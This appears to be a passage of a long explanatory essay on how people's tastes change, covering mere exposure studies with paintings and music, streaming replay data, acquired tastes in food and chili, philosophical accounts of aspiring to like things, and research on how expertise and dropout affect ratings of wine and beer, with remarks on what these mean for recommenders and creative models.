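In one experiment, 87 people rated 64 abstract paintings, half of which they had just seen three times. The average rating was 2.85 out of 5 for both halves. Smith then picked the 20 paintings that had gained most from repetition and tested them on new people. Paintings they had already seen averaged 2.97 and new ones 2.98, so the earlier gains were probably noise. In the largest experiment, 303 people looked at surrealist landscapes that Smith had made with the image generator DALL·E 2. Liking averaged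 3.13 for repeated images and 3.11 for new ones.

Repetition did have an effect when Smith instead asked people how much a painting moved them. They gave new abstract paintings an average rating of 3.19 and repeated ones 2.96. Smith asked for works they found powerful or profound, and a picture may plausibly lose some of its power on the fourth viewing even if people like it as much as before. Training a creative model on likes would not capture this loss.

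These results suggest that a few repetitions in one sitting barely raise average liking, but they don't show that paintings differ from other material. Smith also showed 36 students Chinese characters five times, which is close to the classic experiments, and beauty ratings rose only from 3.38 to 3.44, a small and uncertain increase. The method may have been too weak to produce the effect with any material. Cutting spread his showings over weeks and asked people to choose between two similar pictures. Such a choice may pick up a slight preference that a five-point scale misses.

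People can come to like some paintings more through repeated exposure if they have a task to do with them. *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* (Belke, Leder and Carbon, 2015) compared easy portraits by painters such as Leonardo da Vinci and Manet with challenging ones by painters such as Picasso and Baselitz. People rated their liking for ten portraits from 1 to 7. Some then judged every portrait on 20 different scales. Others just looked at each portrait 20 times, either for about three seconds or for half a second at a time. Everyone then rated their liking again. The table gives the averages for the half of each group who knew less about art.

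| Portraits | What people did in between | Liking before | Liking after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging | Judged them on 20 scales | 2.72 | 3.78 |
| Challenging | Looked, 3 seconds each time | 3.00 | 2.90 |
| Challenging | Looked, half a second each time | 3.06 | 3.27 |
| Easy | Judged them on 20 scales | 4.30 | 4.42 |
| Easy | Looked, 3 seconds each time | 4.02 | 4.22 |
| Easy | Looked, half a second each time | 4.04 | 4.30 |

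Only the first row shows a reliable change. Ratings rose by about a point on a seven-point scale, a large increase that nearly closed the gap between the difficult portraits and the easy ones. The tendency of low ratings to rise the second time doesn't explain this, because it would also have raised ratings in the groups that only looked at the portraits. Each group had only 11 or 12 people, so the size of the rise is uncertain. A second experiment with different portraits found a similar rise, from 2.48 to 3.25.

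Belke and colleagues think that judging the portraits made people work out their possible meanings, and that doing so is the pleasure of difficult art. The scales may also have worked more simply, by giving people words for what they saw or leading them to think there was something worth judging. Either way, what a person does while looking at a difficult picture seems to matter more than how many times they see it. Kirby's experiments on rehearsal are broadly consistent with this.

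### Songs that people replay

Music is better for studying exposure effects because people choose to replay it. Fans play the same song 40 times in two months, which hardly anyone does with a novel.

Attention also changes how exposure affects liking for music. In the three experiments in *Liking and memory for musical stimuli as a function of exposure* (Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, 2004), people heard some pieces more often than others, either while concentrating on the music or while it was incidental. After incidental listening, people preferred the pieces they had heard more often, especially when the material was close to real music. After focused listening, liking for the most realistic music rose with exposure and then fell. This inverted U was weaker or absent for less realistic material.

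Differences like these may partly explain why Montoya and colleagues found no inverted U for sounds. The result also suggests that people can keep liking a song more as they hear it again in the background, even after the number of plays at which close listeners start to like it less.

Other reviewers have found more support for the inverted U in music. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) reports that Chmiel and Schubert reviewed more than a century of research on musical preference and judged 50 of 57 studies compatible with the curve. However, this count includes studies that found only part of it. A steady rise counts as the left side and a steady fall as the right side, so few results could have counted against it. In one experiment, people heard pieces 28 times over about four weeks and liked them more and more, with no sign of a peak, which would count as the left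 side.

Sguerra and colleagues at Deezer, a French streaming company, looked for the curve in the company's listening records. They followed listeners for two months across the 124 tracks of seven albums released on the same day in November 2021. To have enough repetitions, they kept only the 125,000 users who had encountered at least one of the tracks 40 times. Each time a track came on, they recorded whether the person listened for at least 30 seconds or skipped it sooner.

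They left out the first encounter, when people may listen out of curiosity, and fitted this curve to the rest:

interest = 0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x²

Here x is the number of times the track has come on. As with the curves in the meta-analysis, interest peaks at b/(2c), which is 0.0048 / 0.0004, or 12 exposures. The chance that someone keeps listening is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the interest value.

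The rise is small. On the fitted curve, the chance of listening past 30 seconds is about 79% at the second exposure, just under 80% at the twelfth, and about 75% by the fortieth. The curve does not fit the data perfectly, so the true rise may be somewhat larger. The pattern of a rise followed by a fall is clearer than the size of the rise, because with millions of records even a change of less than a percentage point is easy to detect.

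For 30 classic rock albums, such as *Dark Side of the Moon* and *Nevermind*, the researchers found that the chance of listening declined slowly from the start, with no initial rise. The fitted peak was at minus 32 exposures. A negative count is impossible, but one would expect a negative estimate if most listeners, who already knew these songs, had passed their peak years ago.

That explanation is sensible, but the two sets of listeners may have been different people, and a fan playing a new Adele album differs in many ways from someone playing Pink Floyd. The new-album listeners were also unusual because anyone who tired of a track after eight plays and stopped never reached 40, so the data leave out the people who tired fastest. The peak for ordinary listeners could well come earlier. Playing a song for 30 seconds also doesn't show that someone likes it, because they may be unable to skip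 it, for example in the shower.

The peak also differed from song to song, even within Adele's album *30*. Sguerra and colleagues suggest that songs that peak early already sound familiar to listeners on first hearing. If so, some of people's liking for old songs carries over to new ones that resemble them.

### The same picture or the same style?

All the art experiments up to this point, apart from a further one by Belke and colleagues, tested people on the very works they had been looking at. The philosopher Nanay, in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, thinks this limits what anyone can conclude from them. He distinguishes between two claims that both go by the name of mere exposure:

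- Seeing a particular thing repeatedly makes people like that thing more.
- Seeing many things of one kind makes people like other things of that kind more, including ones they have never seen.

In his example, someone who keeps seeing one exact shade of purple may come to prefer that shade. Whether someone who sees many purples will come to prefer a purple they have never seen is a separate question. Similarly, a student who has seen one Alfred Sisley landscape four times may like it more, but we can't infer from this how much the student likes Sisley's other landscapes.

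Nanay cares about this because he wants to know whether there are facts about which art is good. Exposure might explain why whole groups of critics agree about whole styles if liking spreads to other works in the same style, but not if people only come to like the individual pictures they have seen. He suggests that film critics who grew up on Antonioni and Bergman admire Béla Tarr and Abbas Kiarostami today because the newer films are composed in a similar way. This is weak evidence, since people who already enjoyed slow, carefully framed films were probably more likely to become that sort of critic.

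Nanay is right that Cutting's studies don't establish carry-over to new works, but they don't count against it either. Cutting always compared two pictures by the same artist in much the same style. If seeing one Sisley makes people like all Sisleys slightly more, both pictures in a pair would gain, and the gain would cancel out when students chose between them. His method could detect only an effect specific to the individual picture. Cutting agrees that a different experiment would be worth doing. He proposes showing people many Sisley landscapes and then testing whether they like other Sisley landscapes more, perhaps compared with landscapes by Pissarro.

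The distinction matters a great deal for a personalized creative model, because its users mostly see new works. The Deezer curve applies directly to a streaming service, which plays the same song again, but an image generator makes a new picture each time. A user might look at 500 watercolor landscapes from a generator in a month, each of them once. If exposure only affects liking for the individual picture, her taste should hardly change. If it carries over, she has had something like 500 exposures to one style. She could like the style more at first, but in typical experiments liking begins to fall after about 60 exposures, so she could end up sick of it.

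Carry-over also affects how a model should use her answers. In a profile like the one Bai and colleagues built, a choice about one picture changes the predictions for every picture with similar attributes. Suppose she prefers a print because it has hung over her desk for a year. The program would treat this as a preference for muted greens like those in the print and make more pictures with them. If her liking for the print doesn't carry over to similar pictures, the new ones will disappoint her.

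### Evidence that liking spreads to new things

The best evidence for carry-over comes from simple material. In 1983, Gordon and Holyoak showed people strings of letters that followed hidden rules. Afterwards, people preferred new strings that followed the same rules to new strings that broke them. Since both sets were new, the preference must have come from resemblance to the strings they had already seen.

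Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc found something similar in 2000 with Chinese characters and polygons. According to Cutting, exposure raised liking more for the exact items people had seen than for unseen items of the same kind. Liking also rose for quite different items, perhaps because people's mood had improved. A better mood would make people like new pictures in the familiar style more, but it would do the same for everything else, so it would not change which style they prefer.

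Rhodes, Halberstadt and Brajkovich reported in 2001 that the effect of exposure carries over to new faces. According to Nanay, people who had seen several faces came to like a blend of them that they had never seen. This is closer to what happens when a user asks a generator for variations on a favorite image. But a blend contains much of the original faces, while a new painting in a familiar style may share only brushwork and colors with the old ones.

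What people notice in a work may determine how far their liking carries over to new works. Nanay cites an experiment by Craver-Lemley and Bornstein with a drawing that can look like either a duck or a rabbit. Repeated exposure to the drawing made people like rabbits more, but only if they had seen it as a rabbit. By the same logic, two people who look at a hundred Impressionist paintings of harbors might develop different preferences, one for loose brushwork and the other for boats.

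Familiarity with a style builds up outside the laboratory. Cutting's students said they recognized 9.4% of the Degas pictures of dancers, compared with 2.7% of all the pictures. Degas made around 600 pictures of dancers, and Cutting suspects that many students recognized the type without having seen the particular picture. In the experiment with 28 hearings of each piece, how much similar music people had listened to before was the best predictor of how much they liked the unknown music. But people listen to similar music because they like it, so this does not show that the listening caused the liking.

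The most direct test with real art, a further experiment by Belke and colleagues, found no carry-over. In it, 24 people rated ten portraits, judged them on 20 scales as before, and then rated ten new portraits by the same ten artists, closely similar in style. Average liking changed by only 0.04, whereas novices' liking had risen by about three quarters of a point when they rated the same challenging portraits again.

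Belke and colleagues take this as evidence that people had come to understand particular portraits and had not simply adapted to the way Baselitz paints a face. That is plausible, but liking for the new easy portraits was 0.94 points lower on the seven-point scale than for the first set. Half the participants saw the two sets in the opposite order, so the drop was not simply due to worse portraits in the second set. The researchers did not expect it and are not sure what caused it.

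People may have been tired of portraits after making 200 judgments. That would have lowered their ratings of every new portrait, and the challenging ones may have held steady only because some liking carried over and offset the fatigue. A group that rated the second set without doing the long task first would have settled this, but the study didn't include one. Alternatively, boredom with a style may carry over more easily than liking for it, though a single unexplained drop among 24 people is not enough to establish this. If it does, that would be a problem for a generator that keeps making small variations on what a user already enjoys.

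### How long do the effects last?

An effect that lasts an afternoon is not drift. The preferences in the experiment by Park, Shimojo and Shimojo were gone within a week.

Cutting's classroom study gave a different result. His students saw each painting in a few two-second glimpses between 12 and 84 days before the test, and their preferences still reflected how often it had appeared. In reviewing earlier research, Cutting also noted that exposure effects tend to be weak when the test comes right after the exposure and stronger when it comes up to two weeks later.

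The difference may come from how the exposures were spaced. Cutting's students saw the same picture on several days spread over a term, never on two class days in a row. People generally remember things better when they see them on separate occasions than all at once, and spacing could also make a picture feel more familiar. The materials and tests also differed, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, using a generator for ten minutes every day could have a more lasting effect than seeing the same number of pictures in one long session.

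Breaks between plays can also weaken boredom. Sguerra and colleagues limited their study to two months partly because they expected that, over a longer period, listeners would forget enough between plays for their interest to decline more slowly. The number of plays is therefore not enough to predict how much someone will like a song, because 40 plays in two months may affect their liking quite differently from 40 plays in ten years.

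Nobody has followed these preferences long enough to say whether they become part of a person's taste. Cutting tested his students only once, at the end of the course. In his library study, exposure could have happened at any point in a student's life, so the results don't show whether a preference formed in childhood or came from a poster seen that month.

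## How do people come to like things they first disliked?

An acquired taste is a lasting liking for something that a person first disliked or was indifferent to. Many adults enjoy black coffee, blue cheese and whisky, which few people like at the first taste. Mere exposure does not obviously explain this, because in Mrkva and Van Boven's slideshows, repetition raised liking for pleasant words but had almost no effect on liking for unpleasant ones. The clearest evidence on how people acquire tastes comes from food, partly because researchers can weigh what people eat as well as ask them what they like.

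### Eight tastings of a disliked vegetable

In *Effects of repeated exposure on acceptance of initially disliked vegetables*, Maier and colleagues (2007) asked 70 mothers of seven-month-old babies to name a vegetable purée that their baby disliked and they would normally not offer again. Forty-nine could name one. For 16 days, these mothers alternated daily between the disliked purée and carrot purée, which the babies liked. At the first tasting of each, the babies ate an average of 39 grams of the disliked purée and 164 grams of carrot. By the eighth tasting, the averages were 174 grams and 186 grams.

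There was no comparison group of babies who went without the disliked vegetable. But the babies ate only slightly more carrot than before, so a growing appetite can't explain much of the rise. A review, *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food*, reports that 63% of the once-disliked vegetables were still liked at follow-up.

Most other trials found the same effect, although few show such a large change. *A Systematic Review of Methods for Increasing Vegetable Consumption in Early Childhood* covers seven studies that gave children 7 to 14 tastings, and all but one found that repeated tasting worked. A meta-analysis of 44 interventions with about 4,000 preschool children found larger effects when the children tasted the vegetable repeatedly, and children ate more as the number of tastings rose. *Increasing vegetable intakes*, a broader review, found more mixed results. Repeated exposure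 succeeded in 16 of 23 trials, but the effects were often small and often appeared in one measure and not in another.

People can also become more willing to eat a food without coming to like it. *To Taste or Not to Taste* describes an eight-month program in American preschools that put certain fruits and vegetables on the menu twice a week. Compared with children at another center, these children became more willing to try three of the nine foods, including turnip and beet, but did not like any of the vegetables more. A child may learn that turnip is harmless, or that adults are pleased when she tries it, and still think it tastes bad.

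Repeated tasting gets children to eat more of a food on average, but individual children respond very differently. In *Learning to Eat Vegetables in Early Life*, researchers gave artichoke purée to 332 young children 5 to 10 times. About 40% ate more as the tastings went on. Another 21% ate nearly everything from the start, 16% were still eating less than 10 grams by the fifth tasting, and the rest followed no clear pattern.

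It is less clear whether an acquired taste extends to similar things. According to *Increasing vegetable intakes*, the gains from repeated tasting tend to be limited to the vegetable that children tasted. Variety may help more than repetition. *The Lasting Influences of Early Food-Related Variety Experience* followed children to age six and found that those who had tasted many different vegetables as babies ate more of the new vegetables offered to them, and liked them more. By analogy, someone who hears one difficult string quartet ten times might come to like that quartet, while someone who hears ten different ones might become more open to new ones. This is a guess, since studies of vegetables can't settle how people come to like music.

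### Learning to enjoy the burn of chili

People can learn to like even the painful burn of chili. Paul Rozin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, noticed that almost everyone over five or six in a Mexican village liked it. None of the village animals preferred chili, although they ate it every day in people's leftovers, he recalls in Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (2010). Daily exposure was evidently not enough for the animals. Rozin did find a few exceptions among pets, which live closely with people. This is consistent with his view, in WGBH's *How do we grow to like the foods we once hated* (2015), that liking chili depends largely on social pressure and teaching.

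Rozin and his colleagues found no sign that people become less sensitive to chili's burn as they come to like it. For *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans* (1980), Rozin and Deborah Schiller gave chili eaters in Mexico and the United States crackers with increasing amounts of pepper extract. Many liked best the strength just below the one they found unpleasant or refused to eat. This is unusual, because liking normally declines gradually once a flavor gets too strong. These people seem to enjoy the burn itself, especially near the limit of what they can stand.

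Rozin later explained this as benign masochism, in which the body reacts as if to a threat, but the person knows there is no danger and enjoys the mismatch. This would also explain why people enjoy roller coasters, frightening films and perhaps sad music, and why animals seldom acquire the taste, since they may not be able to recognize that the burn is harmless.

To test how widely this applies, Rozin and his colleagues asked 243 students and 147 other adults to rate from 0 to 100 how much they liked 29 experiences that most people would expect to be unpleasant. Spicy food averaged 55 and sad music 48. Some of the adults also said whether their favorite version of an experience was the most extreme they could tolerate. About 59% agreed for roller coasters, but only 24% did for painful massages. So the account fits some pleasures much better than others. Because the survey asked people what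 they like now, it provides little evidence about how they came to like it. A person has to eat quite a few painful meals before enjoying the burn, so something other than that enjoyment must keep them eating until then.

### What happens when the pairing stops?

In ordinary life, several things could be causing the new liking at once. A child who learns to like chili tastes it repeatedly, on filling food she already enjoys, with relatives who obviously like it. One way to test whether a factor matters is to remove it and see if the liking remains.

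| What comes with the tasting | What the person may learn | What to expect when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | The food is familiar and safe | Liking should last, unless the familiarity fades |
| A liked flavor, such as sugar | Some of the liking for sugar attaches to the food | The plain food should keep some of its gain. If sugar only hid the bitterness, liking should drop at once |
| Calories | The flavor means a full stomach | Liking should fade as the food stops being filling |
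| A pleasant event | The food recalls a good feeling | Liking should weaken, perhaps without disappearing |
| Other people who enjoy it | The food is normal, or part of belonging | Liking should last if the person now enjoys the food, but eating should stop if it was only for approval |

The fourth row is an example of evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like something more or less because it has appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant. For example, someone might like a song more because it played during a good holiday. In *Evaluative conditioning in humans* (2010), Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues pooled 214 studies and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, something paired with a pleasant event would get a higher rating than something without that pairing about 64 times in 100. The effect is almost exactly as large as the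 mere exposure effect in Bornstein's meta-analysis.

Hofmann and colleagues found that the effect gets weaker after people repeatedly see the item without the pleasant event. But results vary between experiments, and in some the liking hardly faded. A person may therefore keep liking a song from a holiday through years of ordinary listening, or may gradually lose the association that made them like it.

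Pairing a food with a liked flavor also has some support. *A method to "gamify" exposure to vegetable flavor* describes an experiment in which children tasted some vegetables with added glucose six times. Afterwards they liked those vegetables more than the others, even without the glucose. In another experiment, toddlers got a new vegetable purée plain, with sugar or with oil. All three groups ate more of the vegetable afterwards, even without the sugar or oil, and were still eating more during a five-month follow-up. Because the plain group improved too, repeated tasting was probably enough for most of the toddlers.

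In a trial with adults, *A Comparison of Mere-Exposure, Flavor–Flavor and Flavor–Nutrient Learning Strategies*, adding a flavor or nutrient to a legume dish may even have made people less likely to come to like it. People rated the dish's flavor from 1 to 10 before and after several weeks of one of three treatments. The average rose from 5.00 to 6.27 with mere exposure, but went from 5.08 to 4.80 with a flavor pairing and from 5.09 to 5.00 with a nutrient pairing. However, each group had only 22 to 25 people, and a reliable rise in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the treatments differ.

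Pairing seems most useful when a food is so unpleasant that people won't keep tasting it. Repeated tasting failed to increase liking in only one of the seven studies, which used Brussels sprouts, a very bitter vegetable. Children came to like cauliflower through tasting alone, but they liked sprouts more only when the sprouts came with a flavor they already enjoyed. *Improving Children's Diets by Introducing Fruits and Vegetables in Group-Based Settings* reports that children ate more raw broccoli with a familiar sauce, while repeated exposure alone had no effect. The sauce may only have covered the taste. A test with plain broccoli some months later would show whether the children had come to like it.

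There is surprisingly little experimental evidence on the influence of other people, given how much weight Rozin puts on it. Of the 52 interventions reviewed in *Increasing vegetable intakes*, only one relied on role models alone. An older experiment did find that preschool children came to prefer a vegetable after watching another child eat it. According to the review, many trials of plain exposure included praise or adults who ate the food themselves, so other people's influence may explain some of the success credited to tasting.

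It can be hard to tell whether someone likes an activity or only its outcome. In *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, Chapman and Gneezy (2024) suggest imagining a magic button that delivers the outcome without the activity. Someone who drinks coffee only for the caffeine would press the button and skip the coffee, while someone who has acquired the taste would still enjoy a good decaf, even alone.

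### Music and pictures that are hard at first

People can learn to like a food because it provides calories or comes with a sauce they enjoy. Music offers neither, so a listener who wants to enjoy a difficult string quartet has to rely on repetition, company, pleasant associations and learning what to listen for.

Judging a work good is different from liking it, so a good argument alone won't make someone like a work. Arielli (2024), in *A Taste for Habits*, gives the example of atonal music, which is written without a home key and sounds harsh to many people. A critic might convince a listener that an atonal piece is important, and the listener might sincerely praise it but still not enjoy it. Arielli thinks the listener also has to build new habits of listening, which takes time and may fail.

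The closest thing to the vegetable trials is Belke and colleagues' experiment, in which novices liked challenging portraits about a point more after judging them on 20 scales. Even then, their average rating was just below the middle of the seven-point scale, so they had only gone from dislike to near indifference. A convincing study would recruit people who turn the music off, play it to them on separate days over several weeks, and show that they then chose to play it in private.

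There is much less evidence on dissonant music than on vegetables. Mencke, Seibert and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the aesthetic experience of classic–romantic and contemporary classical music*, point out that much of the research behind current theories of musical experience concerns Western tonal music. They used interviews to compare how people experience classic-romantic and contemporary classical music. Interviews are useful for finding out what people enjoy in contemporary music, but someone explaining how she came to love Schoenberg twenty years ago may well misremember, and people who tried such music and gave up are less likely to be interviewed.

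### Can a person decide to like something?

Suppose a man tries to acquire a taste for atonal music. Those who love it could tell him why it is worth hearing, but he can't yet hear what they mean, so he doesn't fully share their reasons. If he does it to impress his friends, he understands his reason, but it is a reason to seem to like the music. It is puzzling how he could rationally pursue the music for its own sake before he values it.

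The philosopher Kevin Melchionne argues that people acquire a taste on purpose, by acting as if they already like something in the hope that they eventually will. He contrasts this with discovered taste, as when someone tries sushi for the first time and finds it delicious. Melchionne thinks acquired tastes have a place in developing a person's overall taste, but he worries about self-deception. A person can want so much to be someone who likes contemporary art that he believes he does, and someone who relies too much on acquired tastes may end up with a distorted idea of what he enjoys.

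In *Notes on the Self-Manipulation of Taste*, Arielli (2016) objects to the idea that deliberately changing one's taste betrays a true self. Upbringing, biology and culture shape people's existing tastes, mostly without their noticing, so it is hard to see why those tastes are more authentic than the ones they choose. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the man is deceiving himself about enjoying the music now. The magic button is a better test of that than the history of his taste.

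The philosopher Agnes Callard asks why it makes sense to try to like something one does not yet like. She calls this effort aspiration, rationally working to care about something new that one only partly understands. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) and her later book *Aspiration*, she argues that aspirants act on "proleptic" (roughly, anticipating) reasons, which combine something that appeals to them now with the value they hope to grasp later.

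Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. The student wants a good grade and may promise herself chocolate for sitting through a symphony, incentives a real music lover wouldn't need. But she would turn down an easy way to a good grade if it taught her nothing about music. Callard thinks that neither love of music nor the grade alone explains why the student listens. She has one reason with two sides, rather than two separate reasons that add up, because she is between the person she was and the person she is trying to become.

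Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that learning to like something requires a new kind of reason. He once hated running but wanted to enjoy it. At first he ran because he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. Running then got easier, he noticed new things in it, and eventually he loved it for itself. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, though those reasons changed. He also points out that people often act on goals they can't fully explain. A student learning to appreciate music can say that music seems valuable to her and that people she respects love it, which is enough to make sense of what she does.

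If the runner had wanted only fresh air and a clear head, though, he could have gone for walks. He also wanted to enjoy running, and Callard would say that this wish needs explaining. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, explains it more simply, arguing that Callard makes the student too ignorant and leaves out desire. A person who takes up music has usually heard something she already likes, perhaps one passage that she wants to hear again, and that partial pleasure keeps her going. This fits many cases well, including the whisky drinker who hates the burn but likes the smell. It fits less well when the first encounter is entirely unpleasant, and then the motivation may have to come from the example of other people.

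### Tastes that nobody set out to acquire

*Acquired Taste* (Arielli, 2018) distinguishes between people who pick up a taste from their surroundings and people who deliberately work on one. Maier's babies belong to the first group, and Mexican children who come to like chili presumably do too. The food trials show that a person can acquire a taste without intending to, provided that someone else keeps serving the food.

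Wanting to like something probably matters most when nobody else is arranging the exposure. People cannot choose to enjoy a thing, so Arielli lists indirect methods, such as repeating the experience, spending time with people who like it, and comparing it with something they already enjoy. All of these methods arrange further exposure or change what a person notices. Chapman and Gneezy leave open whether adults who are paid to repeat a disliked activity can come to enjoy it if they do not want to change.

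People who acquire a taste without noticing may also be less able to resist or explain it. But Hofmann and colleagues found larger conditioning effects in people who were aware of which things had appeared together, so hidden influences aren't necessarily stronger. A deliberate taste may be less stable than one acquired unnoticed if it depends on an outside motive. Arielli mentions the criticism that someone who takes up opera to fit in with a group will drop it when they leave.

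### When the first rejection ends the exposure

Children usually need eight to ten tastings to accept a vegetable, according to *Developing Healthy Food Preferences in Preschool Children*. *Complementary Feeding Strategies to Facilitate Acceptance of Fruits and Vegetables* reports that parents often stop before the fifth because they conclude that the child dislikes it. They are usually right about the dislike, but they mistakenly assume it will last.

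A recommender or creative model that drops whatever a user rejects would make the same mistake faster. In an invented example, a listener has an 80% chance of skipping the first atonal piece she gets. Each piece after that lowers the chance by 10 percentage points, whether or not she skips it, so she has a 10% chance of skipping the eighth. The table shows how many such listeners would reach the eighth piece under different rules, assuming each decision is otherwise independent.

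| The system stops offering atonal music after | Listeners who reach the eighth piece |
|---|---|
| The first skip | 0.4% |
| The third skip | 20% |
| The fifth skip | 80% |

Under the strictest rule, nearly everyone in the example loses the chance to acquire a taste they could have acquired. The system's records would also make the rule look accurate, because no later "like" could appear after a skip to contradict it.

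The numbers would be different for real listeners, and skipping a song after two seconds probably gives less exposure than eating a spoonful of purée. Some people would never come to like the music, like the 16% of children who kept refusing artichoke. Others would like it less each time they heard it, as students did when they repeatedly saw Kinkade's paintings. A system that kept serving everything its users rejected would therefore drive users away.

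Unlike a recommender, a generator can make the equivalent of broccoli with sauce. It could put unfamiliar harmonies under a kind of melody the listener already likes, then reduce the familiar part over several weeks. The food experiments suggest that this might help with material people won't otherwise stay with. They also suggest checking now and then whether the listener likes the harmonies without the melody, since she may have been enjoying only the melody.

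## What does growing expertise change in a person's taste?

Someone who acquires a taste for whisky or atonal music may go on to learn a lot about it, and experts often prefer different examples from everyone else. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analyzed 17 blind tastings in the United States, where 506 volunteers rated 523 wines as bad, okay, good or great. Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew what the wines were or what they cost. About 12% of the tasters had some wine training, such as a sommelier course.

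If one wine cost ten times as much as another, untrained tasters would on average rate the more expensive one about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale, and trained tasters would rate it about 7 points higher. The difference between the groups is fairly clear, but whether trained tasters actually prefer expensive wine is uncertain. Price and training together explained only about half a percent of the variation in ratings.

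Goldstein and colleagues leave open whether wine courses teach people to enjoy expensive wine, because people with an unusual palate may be more likely to take a course.

### Who becomes an expert?

An invented example shows how large this selection problem can be. Of 100 students, 20 rate abstract art 5 out of 7 and the other 80 rate it 3. Ten of the 20 fans go on to study art, and so do four of the other 80. Even if nobody's taste changes, the art students' ratings will average about 4.4 and everyone else's about 3.2.

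*The development of visual aesthetic sensitivity in students in China* reports that art majors scored higher than other students on aesthetic sensitivity and concludes that artistic training improves it. But the study tested each student only once, so the art majors may have scored just as high before they enrolled.

Differences between expert and novice taste also seem to vary by culture. In *The role of expertise and culture in visual art appreciation*, Western experts had a weaker preference for representational over abstract paintings than Western novices did, but Indian experts preferred representational paintings as strongly as Indian novices. This may be because art education teaches different things in the two cultures or attracts different people.

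### Half an hour of art history

Teaching novices and testing them before and after avoids much of the selection problem, especially if the researchers choose at random who gets the lesson. In *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, van Paasschen, Bacci and Melcher (2015) did this with 40 novices in Italy. They also tested 20 experts, mostly artists, art teachers, art students and museum workers.

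Everyone first rated abstract works and portraits on a computer. When asked whether they would hang a work at home, experts gave an average of 4.1 out of 7 and novices 3.6. A gap of that size could easily arise just because people who like such art are more likely to become experts. Several days later, a randomly chosen half of the novices watched a 30-minute video about the artists, styles and history, which showed none of the works in the test. Right afterwards, everyone rated the originals at the museum, including many they had not yet seen.

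The experts and the untrained novices liked the new works in the museum less than the ones they had rated on a screen, perhaps because they were tired. The trained novices' liking did not reliably fall. This is only slight evidence that the video lesson helped, because Van Paasschen and colleagues expected the groups' ratings to change by different amounts but report no such difference. They found the effect only by testing each group separately. Knowledge also seems an odd explanation, since the experts knew the most and their liking still fell. The researchers suggest that the trained novices may have felt special, or felt they should make an effort after the lesson.

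Bara, Cross and Ramsey (2025), in *The role of art knowledge training on aesthetic judgements and executive functions*, ran larger experiments. In one, 71 students rated paintings before and after a 22-minute video about the Spanish Impressionist Joaquín Sorolla. They judged how pleasing, emotional and skilfully painted each one was, and how well they understood it. All four ratings rose more for the Sorollas in the video than for Realist paintings it didn't cover.

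The students also gave high ratings to Sorollas they had never seen. In a second experiment, with 480 students, the high ratings extended to paintings by William Merritt Chase, a similar Impressionist, but not to those by Paul Gauguin, whose style is different. The researchers conclude that the learning carried over to similar art. However, nobody rated the new paintings before the video, so those paintings may have been more appealing to begin with.

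Comparing videos of different lengths provides a better test. In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned students to watch about 5, 10, 16 or 22 minutes, and everyone rated the same paintings. The two longer videos raised students' ratings of how well they understood the new Sorollas and how skilful the paintings were, but made no clear difference to how pleasing students found them. Longer videos raised pleasure ratings for the earlier paintings, but about as much for the Realist ones as for the Sorollas, so students may just have become more generous in their ratings. The lesson seems to have changed what students thought of Sorolla's work more than how much they liked it. Students rated the paintings right after the video, so the experiment doesn't show whether any change lasted.

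Art lessons also involve looking at many pictures, which might change taste even if students learn nothing about art. *Taste in Art* (Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring, 2017) compared three lectures. An art history lecture raised ratings of all the art images tested. A lecture that showed microscope images of stained tissue raised ratings of certain abstract paintings. A lecture on the history of a town, with no pictures, raised none. Seeing colorful shapes thus seems to have been enough to make people like some abstract art more.

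### Five levels of beer drinker

A half-hour lesson is a poor substitute for years of experience. Review websites offer a longer record, because the same people rate hundreds of beers or films there over the years. *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs* (McAuley and Leskovec, 2013) used 15 million ratings of beer, wine, food and films to build an early model of how taste changes with experience.

They started from a standard recommender, which predicts a rating like this:

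rating = a + b(user) + b(item) + match(user, item)

Here a is a general baseline, b(user) is how generously the person rates, b(item) is how much people like the item, and the match is how well the item's features suit the person's tastes. McAuley and Leskovec used five versions of each term, one for each level of experience.

The program then repeats two steps until the levels stop changing. First, it uses everyone's current levels to find the values that best predict the ratings at each level. Then it uses those values to find the sequence of levels that best fits each person's reviews in date order. Levels can only stay the same or rise, so a person's reviews could have levels 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, but not 1, 3, 2. The data don't identify any experts, and McAuley and Leskovec acknowledge that "experience" is their interpretation of the levels.

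On each user's most recent reviews, the model's squared prediction errors were on average 14% smaller than those of the standard recommender and 10% smaller than those of a model in which the whole community's taste changed together over time. Each person's ratings therefore seem to change at their own pace. But some of this may be a change in how people use the rating scale, since newcomers also learn a site's rating habits. On the wine site, for example, scores below 85 out of 100 are rare.

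The table shows how many stars, out of five, different styles add to or take off a typical rating on the beer site RateBeer.

| Style | Beginners (level 1) | Experts (level 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Pale lager | −0.52 | −0.63 |
| Premium lager | −0.25 | −0.29 |
| Unblended lambic, a sour beer | +0.14 | +0.24 |
| Double IPA, a strong bitter ale | +0.26 | +0.29 |
| Imperial stout | +0.31 | +0.34 |

Experts mostly like and dislike the same beers as beginners, but more strongly. The differences are small for whole styles but reach about half a star for some individual beers. McAuley and Leskovec call strong ales an acquired taste, but the beginners in this data already like them. People who join a beer-rating website are probably already used to bitterness, so the data may not cover the period when they went from disliking it to liking it.

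### When the less committed leave

Dropout can make a group seem to have learned to like something when none of its members has. Suppose 100 people join a beer site. Fifty give strong ales 4 stars and fifty give them 2, for an average of 3. A year later, nobody has changed their mind, but only 40 of those who gave 4 stars and 10 of those who gave 2 remain, so the average is now 3.6.

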